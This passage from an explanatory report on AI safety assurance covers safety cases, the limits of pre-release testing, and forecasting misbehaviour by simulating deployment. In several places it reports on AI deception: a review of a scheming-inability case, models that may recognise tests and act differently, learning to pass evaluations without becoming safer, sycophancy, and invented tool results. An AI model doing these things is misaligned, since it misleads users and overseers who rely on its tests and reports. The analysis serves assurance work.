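Professional safety cases have the same gaps. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that such harm requires both great stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), and that tests showed the model lacked at least one of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they judged that the tests moderately supported the claim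 that the model did not show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

The reviewers also found that the case did not define the system, because "AI model" might or might not include memory, tools and guardrails. The case described the environment only as "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. As for duration, DeepMind assumed that a model's result also covered models built before the next regular round of tests. The reviewers wanted an argument for this assumption, especially since developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the case relied on models lacking.

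Some parts of the review are less convincing than others. Barrett and colleagues dispute the premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. They cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The second loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Bloomfield also helped invent the review method, so the review is not an independent test of it. And the reviewers held DeepMind's case to the standard for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had meant it only as research.

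### The debate over safety cases for frontier AI

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Other British industries followed after disasters of their own, including the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Under this approach, a regulator sets goals, and the operator meets them by whatever means suit its plant and has to argue that it has done so.

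In 2024 Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A developer would set out a safety objective, an argument, the evidence and the scope, and reviewers would presume the system unsafe until the argument convinced them. In their example, the developer must show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million a year. The example case expires once improvements to the system use up a safety margin. They favoured safety cases over fixed rules because AI changes quickly and developers know more about it than regulators do. They conceded that outsiders can scrutinise rules more easily and that regulators can enforce them more consistently.

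Leading companies have since taken different approaches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. Anthropic formerly required an "affirmative case" about the risks of misaligned models once its models crossed a threshold in AI research ability, but in February 2026 it rewrote its policy around Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. Its Risk Reports estimate the overall risk and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify it. This does not require risk to stay under a limit, so a large enough benefit can justify a high risk.

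*The BIG Argument*, by a group at the University of York, objects to studying the model in isolation. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the case should weigh safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy, connect the social and technical sides, and build on established safety practice. Arguments about the models support arguments about each whole system, which in turn support an ethical argument at the top. Habli and colleagues illustrate the need for context with drips in intensive care. Official procedure requires a written prescription first, but in emergencies nurses may have to give the drug before a doctor has written one. An AI tool that required an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay treatment, and tests of the model alone would be unlikely to reveal this. The York structure also covers whether a system stays safe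 outside its intended context, so the hospital would have to say what happens when the father asks about his toddler.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related criticism of the frontier AI proposals. In other industries, they write, a safety case begins with development and lasts until engineers retire the system. Much of the AI work instead argues, just before deployment, that testers found nothing bad enough to prevent it. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the argument for their safety. If AI developers drop most of the method, they can't rely on its reputation in aviation or nuclear power.

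This is largely right about emphasis, although Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. The reputation of safety cases is the weaker point. Habli and colleagues concede that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory method, and that industries adopt them because they look sensible. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, which is some evidence but still opinion. The York proposal also leaves the hospital with a practical problem, because a case covering the assistant's whole life needs the developer's account of how it trained the model.

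Bloomfield and Rushby worry that assurance may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its conclusions to the public. They attribute no modern aircraft accident to a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, at the hospital, a flawless case about record checks would not protect a patient who takes a weekly tablet every day because an answer was ambiguous. They think random testing and deliberate attacks on a model give "very low confidence", and they would add safeguards outside the model.

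The most serious objection to safety cases is that a completed case may reassure managers and regulators while the danger remains. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing such cases would be bad for researchers' thinking, because anyone who sets out to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons that it is. Bowen and colleagues fear that developers could stop testing once they have one compelling argument.

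Feakins and colleagues answer that these objections apply to the deployment-only version. In their view, a proper case collects evidence about risks from the start of development, and engineers keep evaluating military equipment until they retire it. This addresses Bowen's worry fairly well, at least in theory, but Greenblatt's less well, because a company that gathers evidence for years still has a reason to interpret it favourably.

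Two other replies address that motive more directly. Bloomfield and Rushby, who regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, recommend counter-cases, in which someone argues as strongly as possible that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside review. Their own work is some evidence that such review finds real gaps, but not that it changes what companies release. The hospital could produce a counter-case by having a pharmacist and an engineer spend a week arguing that the assistant will mislead more than 36 patients about their records by the end of March. Outside review on the scale of the DeepMind exercise would be harder to fit in, because that exercise took three months, as long as the whole period that the hospital's claim covers.

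## How deployed AI differs from conventional engineered systems

The hospital's assurance case depended on the system staying as it was in December and on patients' conversations resembling the staged ones. Engineers make similar assumptions about nearly everything they build, and aviation's safety record has justified them. AI weakens some of these assumptions slightly and invalidates others, as a comparison of three systems shows.

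An aircraft's control computer runs conventional software that engineers wrote line by line. A self-driving car combines machine learning, which it uses to recognise its surroundings, with a lot of conventional engineering. A general-purpose agent is a language model given instructions and tools to do whatever computer work its user asks for, from writing software to booking travel.

| | Aircraft control computer | Self-driving car | General-purpose agent | Difference |
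|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Covers the whole function | Covers traffic rules, but not what a pedestrian looks like | Covers a few limits | Kind |
| Knowledge of why it works | Nearly complete | Good for braking, poor for recognition | Very little | Kind |
| Range of uses | One function, trained crew | One function, in stated conditions | Any task people do at a computer | Degree |
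| Stability | Rare, reviewed changes | Regular updates | Frequent changes, some unannounced | Degree, unless the model learns in use |
| People who adapt to it | Few | Other drivers, vandals | Every user and attacker | Degree |
| Copies that can fail together | One aircraft type | One fleet | Many unrelated products | Degree |
| Parties in control | Many suppliers, one answerable manufacturer | Usually one operator | Developer, cloud seller, deployer, toolmakers | Degree |
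| Response to being tested | Only if someone programs it | Only if someone programs it | Can arise without anyone intending it | Kind |

### What each difference does to assurance

Conventional assurance assumes a complete specification, which gives the correct response to every input. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, a report by the consultancy Adelard (2026) for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that if anyone could write one, a conventional program could probably do the job. Developers use AI for tasks where nobody can, such as spotting a person in a photograph. They describe the requirement in general terms and supply examples, so the training data serve as the real specification. This is a difference in kind for the system's behaviour as a whole, but not for every property. The hospital can't specify a good answer to every question about medicines,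 but it can define exactly what counts as a false statement about a record.

Assurance also depends on knowing why a system works. Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to be so rare that none is expected in the working life of an aircraft type, which comes to about one per billion flight hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why tests alone can't establish this. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A billion-hour test would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

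Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by studying the design until they have good reason to think it has few or no faults. Given that confidence, a failure-free test supports a forecast about ten times as long as the test. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing is enough to begin, and a failure-free first year then supports a forecast for the second.

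Nobody can study a large neural network this way, because training sets its weights and no engineer chose them for reasons a reviewer could check. For now, this makes large neural networks different in kind from conventional engineered systems. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

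Engineers look for hazards by starting from what a system does and where it operates. This works for an autopilot, and fairly well for a self-driving car restricted to stated conditions, but an AI agent's hazards depend on tasks that its makers can't list. Even a simple request can be ambiguous, since a model asked to polish an essay may be helping a foreign student or a plagiarist. A narrower purpose removes much of the difficulty. A medical advice system, for example, never needs to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its builders can block such requests. These systems differ in how fully their makers can specify their use, and the medical system is closer to the car than to the agent.

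Conventional hazard analysis mostly deals with conditions that don't learn, such as weather and metal fatigue, but deployed AI systems also face people who adapt to them. An attacker can make an image classifier misread a traffic sign by putting small stickers on it. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay was supposed to learn from conversation, but within a day malicious users had taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Well-meaning users adapt too, and Adelard warns that they carry trust built on easy cases over to hard ones, where the system is less reliable. Security engineers have always faced opponents who adapt, so the difference from conventional systems is one of degree, though a large one.

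Engineers often install two of a component because both are unlikely to fail at once. If each fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in 100 million. Identical software breaks this assumption, in aircraft as well as in AI, which is partly why a fault in one aeroplane can ground a whole fleet. With AI, the shared software may be inside products that look unrelated. A hospital's assistant and the reference tool its pharmacist uses to check it could both run on the same model and make the same mistake about a drug.

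An aircraft has parts from many suppliers, but its manufacturer is responsible for the finished product. A hospital using an AI record tool depends on the model's developer, perhaps a cloud company that resells the model, and whoever wrote the tool, and none of them controls the whole system. Critical industries have dealt before with bought-in components of unknown origin, which they call "software of uncertain pedigree", and Bloomfield and Rushby describe their approach to AI as very similar.

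Finally, a test is informative only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Ordinary software can also behave differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests were running. But engineers had written that software, and other engineers could find it. A language model may come to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it.

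### The sceptic's reply

A sceptical software engineer could object that this section compares AI with only the best conventional engineering. Most software has no full specification, people use it in ways nobody planned, and it updates itself overnight. Even in critical systems, the specification often fails, as it did with the 737 MAX. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, contributed to miscarriages of justice, and people had great difficulty proving that it was at fault.

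Sceptics are right that many differences between deployed AI and conventional engineered systems are only of degree, but their argument is weaker when it comes to understanding why a system works. When a conventional program fails, an engineer can find the faulty lines, change them and retest whatever depends on them, though software teams often do this badly. Adelard writes that nobody can feasibly predict the effect of correcting a trained model, except in the simplest cases. Changing the training data alters the model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to handle well, and even the order of the data can matter. Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software, except in the simplest applications.

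A sceptic could reasonably argue that most uses of AI don't need an airliner's reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a failure rate of around one in a thousand as needing weak assurance, one in a million modest assurance, and one in a billion strong assurance. The hospital's limit of one false statement in 10,000 falls between weak and modest. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing might be enough for some applications at such levels, but they say typical AI benchmarks are not statistically valid. Such testing also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is hard to defend when someone else keeps changing the service.

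### How faults changed the answers of a fixed model

Anthropic's account of its serving faults in August and September 2025 is good evidence that an AI service can change without retraining. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

On August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model began going to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased this share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

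The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were wrongly routed also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 but did not finish rolling it out to every platform until September 18, more than six weeks after the fault began.

A repair exposed another fault. Claude writes by computing a probability for each possible next word and picking from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected what they thought was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt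 could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

If a fault like the routing error had affected 0.8% of the hospital's conversations, it would have affected 160 a day, and the hospital's staff would have had no change of their own to investigate as the cause.

These faults in Claude can fairly be called ordinary software bugs, since they involved routing, configuration and a compiler, but they were harder to notice in an AI system. If a payroll program miscalculates someone's pay, anyone can find the error by redoing the sum. Claude's faults sometimes produced obvious nonsense, but often only a worse answer, and Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since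 said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

### Models that learn during deployment

In all of these cases, conversations with users did not change the weights. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if they did. Evaluators and users now deal with the same frozen weights, but under continual learning the weights would keep changing in response to use. Developers have good reasons to want this, because a frozen model makes the same mistake on a customer's work even after a hundred corrections.

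An engineer can delete a stored memory or document that causes harm, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old abilities as they learn new ones. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so new learning could overwrite it too.

The Oxford piece uses an imaginary programming assistant to illustrate the problem. The assistant passes its safety tests, then learns more about exploiting software weaknesses from legitimate conversations with security researchers. Users it refuses often say they are professionals, and many are. If the assistant learns from what satisfies people, it will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. Continuous evaluation may not solve the problem, because a model that learns from every interaction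 may also learn from its tests, and could learn to pass them without becoming safer.

The same could happen at the hospital. Patients dislike being told to ring a pharmacist, and some press for a dose until they get one. An assistant that learned from their satisfaction would refer fewer of them each month, and December's results would no longer describe how it behaves.

These are thought experiments, and the piece acknowledges that continual learning was not yet used at scale in frontier models and might be some way off. A developer could also choose a better signal than satisfaction. But the mechanism is plausible, since OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped make ChatGPT more flattering in a single, supervised update. The piece overstates the reliability of current evaluations when it says they stay valid until the next update, because Claude's answers got worse in August 2025 while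 its weights stayed the same.

Suggested remedies for models that keep learning include a limit on how far a model may drift before someone must test it again, logs of what it has learned, and a separation between the parts that learn and the parts that hold safety behaviour. Another is to monitor the internal mechanisms that produce refusals, though the tools for this don't exist yet. Adelard argues that assuring such a model means showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which it considers infeasible in most cases. It would confine these models to uses where any future behaviour is tolerable. They differ fundamentally from conventional engineered systems because they have no fixed version for the safety evidence to describe.

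### "Safe use of AI" and "safe AI"

If nobody can fully understand a model or keep it from changing, the two broad responses are to make the model itself trustworthy or to build a system that stays safe when the model fails. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls these "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and argues that the field is moving towards the wrong one.

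Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems by how much of the work AI does. In a self-driving car, conventional engineering surrounds the AI, and engineers treat the learned part as an untrusted black box that something else must check. In a single-purpose system, such as one for logistics, engineers can still identify the possible harms and work out how reliable each part must be. In products that are little more than a wrapper around a language model, builders tend to rely on the model's own training and instructions for protection. General-purpose agents rely on AI the most. As AI does more of the work, outside checks are reduced, although Bloomfield and Rushby think they become more necessary.

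Training removes faults imperfectly when there are huge numbers of them and each is rare. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, illustrates this with two hypothetical systems. One has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses, and the other has 100,000 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. They could correct every failure they saw in the second system and still leave 99,000 faults in place. If language models are like the second system, correcting failures one at a time will barely improve them. Koopman's numbers only illustrate this possibility, and it would take evidence about actual language models to show whether it is true of them.

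Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want regulators to examine the deployed system and its setting, not just the model, and to require outside monitoring, separation between parts, and designs that fail safely. They ask developers to provide interfaces for customers' own checks. They also want policy to concentrate on near-term harms from capable general-purpose systems, and regard the attention to existential risk as a distraction. That view rests partly on their 2025 belief that human-level general AI was remote, and AI has advanced quickly since. The case for outside checks doesn't depend on that belief, and is if anything stronger for more capable models that nobody can inspect.

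### The case for shaping the model itself

Developers put much of their effort into the model. Besides training it on people's ratings, they can have a second AI rate its answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic's early "constitution" for Claude was a list of a few dozen such principles, including one to choose the response that best respects everyone's privacy. In January 2026, the company replaced the list with a document that explains the company's reasons.

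The case for training a model to behave safely is strongest when the specification is poor, because outside checks catch only what someone thought to check for. A father may ask a hospital's assistant about his toddler in words that no filter recognises, and the child is then safer if the model itself notices that the patient is a child. A model's training also goes with it into every product, including those whose builders add no checks. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the method to a fox guarding the henhouse but concede that it seems "rather effective". They cite a test in which someone told ChatGPT to imagine that it was a robot watching a woman leave a supermarket with heavy bags while reaching for a small child's hand. ChatGPT explained why it would be better to offer to carry some of the bags than to take the child's hand, an answer that would not have needed a rule written for that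 situation.

Training can give a model good judgement, but this does not establish a limit on how often that judgement fails. Deployers can also weaken a model's protections by accident when they train it further for a specific purpose. A safeguard inside the model depends on the same reading of the situation as the answer it is supposed to check, so if the model mistakes a toddler for an adult, both will be wrong.

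The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby end their 2025 paper by telling people to stop trying to align models, but in their longer report they say that both approaches have merit and lie on a spectrum. The main disagreement is over how much credit a model's training should receive in an assurance case. The hospital should prefer a well-trained model because it will make fewer errors for the outside checks to catch, but should not count the training as evidence that the errors stay below one in 10,000.

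### When the outside check needs AI of its own

Safety checks from outside an AI system are easiest to trust when conventional software can do them. If a drone must stay inside a marked block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect when it leaves. Checking that a self-driving car keeps clear of pedestrians is harder, because the check has to locate them, and no conventional program can do that well.

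In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, switching between some of these labels several times. As a result, it never correctly predicted her path. Even a safety program that worked perfectly would have had no better information about her path if it had received the same labels.

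Engineers can give an AI system's safety check its own sensors or a differently trained network. This probably helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can show that the two systems fail independently, because some situations are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. Such an accident probably wasn't in anyone's test data. Bloomfield and Rushby would place modest confidence in an AI check and keep a crude conventional emergency brake behind it. The AI check would make the brake's abrupt stops rare enough to be acceptable.

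Language poses the same problem. To enforce its honesty claim, the hospital can use ordinary software to check whether the assistant opened a record. But checking whether a reply implies that it did requires something that understands sentences, probably another model. Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Unless the designers can avoid using a model as the checker, safe use of AI still depends on assuring a model, though for a much narrower task.

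Designers can sometimes make a system's safety depend less on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a shuttle bus on its own track would not need the sophisticated perception of one that shares the road. Similarly, a hospital that uses an AI assistant could have ordinary software print "record opened" under a reply only when the log shows a successful opening, and tell patients to rely on that line alone. The assistant might still make a false statement, and some patients would believe it, but they would have a dependable signal that involved no AI.

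### What engineers of critical systems now recommend

Adelard's advice to the nuclear regulator is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's, but the two are not independent, since Bloomfield co-wrote Adelard's 2021 report on the same subject. Adelard expects operators to justify the whole system rather than the AI component, using one or more of three claims: the system can tolerate the AI's failures, other components or people prevent those failures from causing harm, or the AI reduces larger risks than it introduces. The last claim still requires the remaining risk to be tolerable.

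All three could apply to the hospital. It can tolerate a clumsy sentence about when to take a vitamin, but it needs a component that blocks a confident guess at a misspelt drug name and sends the patient to a pharmacist. Some patients who can't get through by phone would otherwise guess their dose, so the assistant may prevent more wrong doses than it causes, though the hospital would need to measure that.

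Adelard also suggests that the nuclear industry start with systems that only inform, advise or make small, bounded decisions, and leave fully autonomous ones until later. The hospital's assistant would be an easy case by this standard because it controls nothing, but Adelard assumes a trained operator who can consult other instruments and recognise a wrong answer. Even with such an operator, Adelard warns, people may rely on the AI too much, and organisations may use the human in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors that person could not realistically have detected. A patient reading a dose on her phone has no training and no other instruments to consult, so the hospital can't count her as a safeguard.

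## What testing before release can and cannot show

The hospital can't count on patients to spot a wrong dose, so it wants to find the assistant's faults before any patient encounters them. Pre-deployment testing is any measurement of a system before its release to users, including exam scores, staged conversations and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Such testing finds common faults with little effort, but it is much worse at showing that a fault is rare, mainly because that takes a very large number of tests.

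### How much a clean run proves

If an assistant fails in a fixed share p of conversations, its chance of getting through n independent conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 conversations without a failure, so a clean run of that length is poor evidence that the true rate is any lower. Over 3,000 conversations, the chance drops to 5%.

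To find how many tests the system needs to pass without a failure, the hospital can choose the highest failure rate it will accept, p₀, and use the same formula to solve (1 − p₀)ⁿ = 0.05 for n. This gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p₀). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p₀) is almost exactly −p₀ when p₀ is small, n is about 3/p₀. If the system passes that many tests without a failure, the hospital has 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p₀, meaning that a system with a failure rate of p₀ or higher would pass them all at most one time in 20.

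If 3,000 test conversations produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the assistant's failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. At 20,000 conversations a day, that rate would allow up to 20 failures daily. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and still allows up to two failures a day. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more conversations.

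An assistant has to be much better than the limit to have a decent chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the hospital's limit, would get through 30,000 conversations without a failure only 22% of the time. If the hospital planned from the start to tolerate one failure, it would need about 47,000 conversations to claim the same bound.

The honesty claim allows at most 1 false statement in every 10,000 about records, so the hospital has to count those statements. If one conversation in five contains one, 3,000 staged conversations supply only 600, and finding no false ones bounds the rate at 1 in 200. To get 30,000 statements, the hospital would need about 150,000 realistic conversations. It could instead stage conversations that always invite the assistant to mention the record, but these would resemble patients' conversations less.

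### Aircraft, cars and the price of rare failures

Reliability engineers had reached the same impasse by 1993, when Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applied this formula to flight software at NASA. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail.

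Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. The hospital's assistant benefits similarly, because the hospital can run thousands of test conversations at once. But testers also have to judge whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. A pharmacist who needed three minutes per conversation would spend 1,500 hours, or about 40 working weeks, on 30,000 conversations. Software that reads the log can do most of this judging for the honesty claim, but not for an answer about a misspelt drug name.

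Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, a system that has run for time t₀ without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without one. When t equals t₀, the chance is 50%, the figure Bloomfield and Rushby use in their argument about aircraft. By the same formula, the hospital has about a 13% chance of getting through its first day without a failure after 3,000 test conversations without one, and a 60% chance after 30,000.

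A more confident forecast has to draw on other knowledge, such as the maker's record. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product from the same development method as a separate trial. After n successes in n trials, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, if a developer's last four models all stayed within the hospital's limit, the chance that the next one will is 5 in 6. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate was optimistic, because a new product is rarely similar enough to the old ones.

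*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet did no worse, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without any could be enough for those. The hospital's claims are more like claims about crashes than claims about deaths, so testing can do a lot to support them.

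In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their earlier message still held, though faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. They thought the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the means of deciding whether an answer is correct. When the evidence falls short, they see three honest options: deploy with limited confidence, don't deploy, or openly set a looser requirement for the system's early life.

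### What the arithmetic takes for granted

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a mailing-list post, quotes an exchange in which Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion on the assumption that the car and the way people use it do not change. The failure-free bound also depends on that assumption, as well as on test inputs that are representative of real use and on independent trials. The hospital can't fully satisfy any of these conditions.

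Suppose 2% of real conversations come from patients who are dizzy or in pain and type in fragments, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer in 1% of those conversations. That is 1 in 5,000 of all conversations, or four a day if there are 20,000 conversations a day. If the hospital's staff write 30,000 clear test conversations that include no such patients, the assistant may pass every one, and the hospital will conclude that the rate of dangerous answers is below 1 in 10,000. Another 30,000 test conversations of the same kind would make the hospital more confident in that incorrect estimate.

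Test conversations are not independent when they are near-copies of each other. If staff write 100 basic questions and have software reword each one 30 times, they get 3,000 conversations. But if the assistant fails on either all versions of a question or none, the hospital has only 100 independent trials, and a test with no failures bounds the failure rate at about 3%. Certificates built on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, also require independent samples in their basic form.

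Failures in use also cluster. If the record tool breaks for an hour, more than 800 conversations take place without it, and in many of them the assistant will be more likely to mention a record it can't open. A test run on a day when the tool worked includes none of these conversations.

Every repair changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. Strictly, then, the hospital has to start counting again from zero after it corrects an instruction, which is a good reason to keep the test conversations. Repeating the tests is practical if software does the scoring. But if the hospital reuses the same conversations, staff may adjust the instructions until the assistant passes those particular ones.

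Imperfect scoring also weakens the bound. If scorers catch only half of the failures, 3,000 conversations with no detected failures bound the true failure rate at 1 in 500. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gave a similar caution about its safety tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Replaying real conversations with the next model

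A developer whose earlier model already has users can get realistic test inputs by reusing their conversations. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this. The method, Deployment Simulation, works as follows:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
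2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A second model grades the replies for known misbehaviours, and the share it flags becomes the forecast for each one.
5. After the release, researchers run the same grading on real conversations and compare.

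Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four successive ChatGPT models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They did not replay all of them; about 700,000 were GPT-5.4's own conversations, used mainly to check the forecasts. The sample covered only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts and the developer interface, so it would have left out a product like the hospital's assistant.

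The main trial forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team later found two errors in its comparison figures, and correcting them made the method look slightly worse.

OpenAI usually compares models with "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. For nine kinds of forbidden content, the researchers checked how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in the next model. Among 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist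 content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so they could not show a change.

The 92% overstates how well the simulation predicts changes before a release, because it counts only large changes and nobody knows in advance which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes belonged to GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the predictions for the other nine in retrospect. On the four GPT-5.4 changes, the simulation was right every time and the prompts twice.

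The forecast rates were typically close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so where the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were far larger, as some of the rates for GPT-5.4 show:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
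|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The figures for tool results matter most to the hospital, since a false claim to have opened a record belongs in this category. The rate of this misbehaviour more than tripled between one model and its successor, to about 1 reply in 480, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. A hospital that switched models because of better exam scores would have had no warning of the increase. The forecast for untrue statements was that the rate would halve, but it rose by a fifth. The calculator forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

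Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, it did better in 8. Forecasts are probably most useful for these large changes, but a hospital planning a routine update could do nearly as well on average by using last month's rates.

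Much of the error came from the simulation's software, which differed from the software that served real users. The researchers separated this cause from changes in what users asked by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. With perfectly realistic software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering may remove the worst errors. Changes during a model's deployment are harder to deal with. In the typical category, rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept updating the system prompt. A forecast that is right at release may therefore be wrong a month later.

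OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations. Because the researchers regenerate only one reply, they can't see what a patient would do next, such as pressing for a dose after the assistant refers her to a pharmacist. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates.

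### Simulated tools and public conversations

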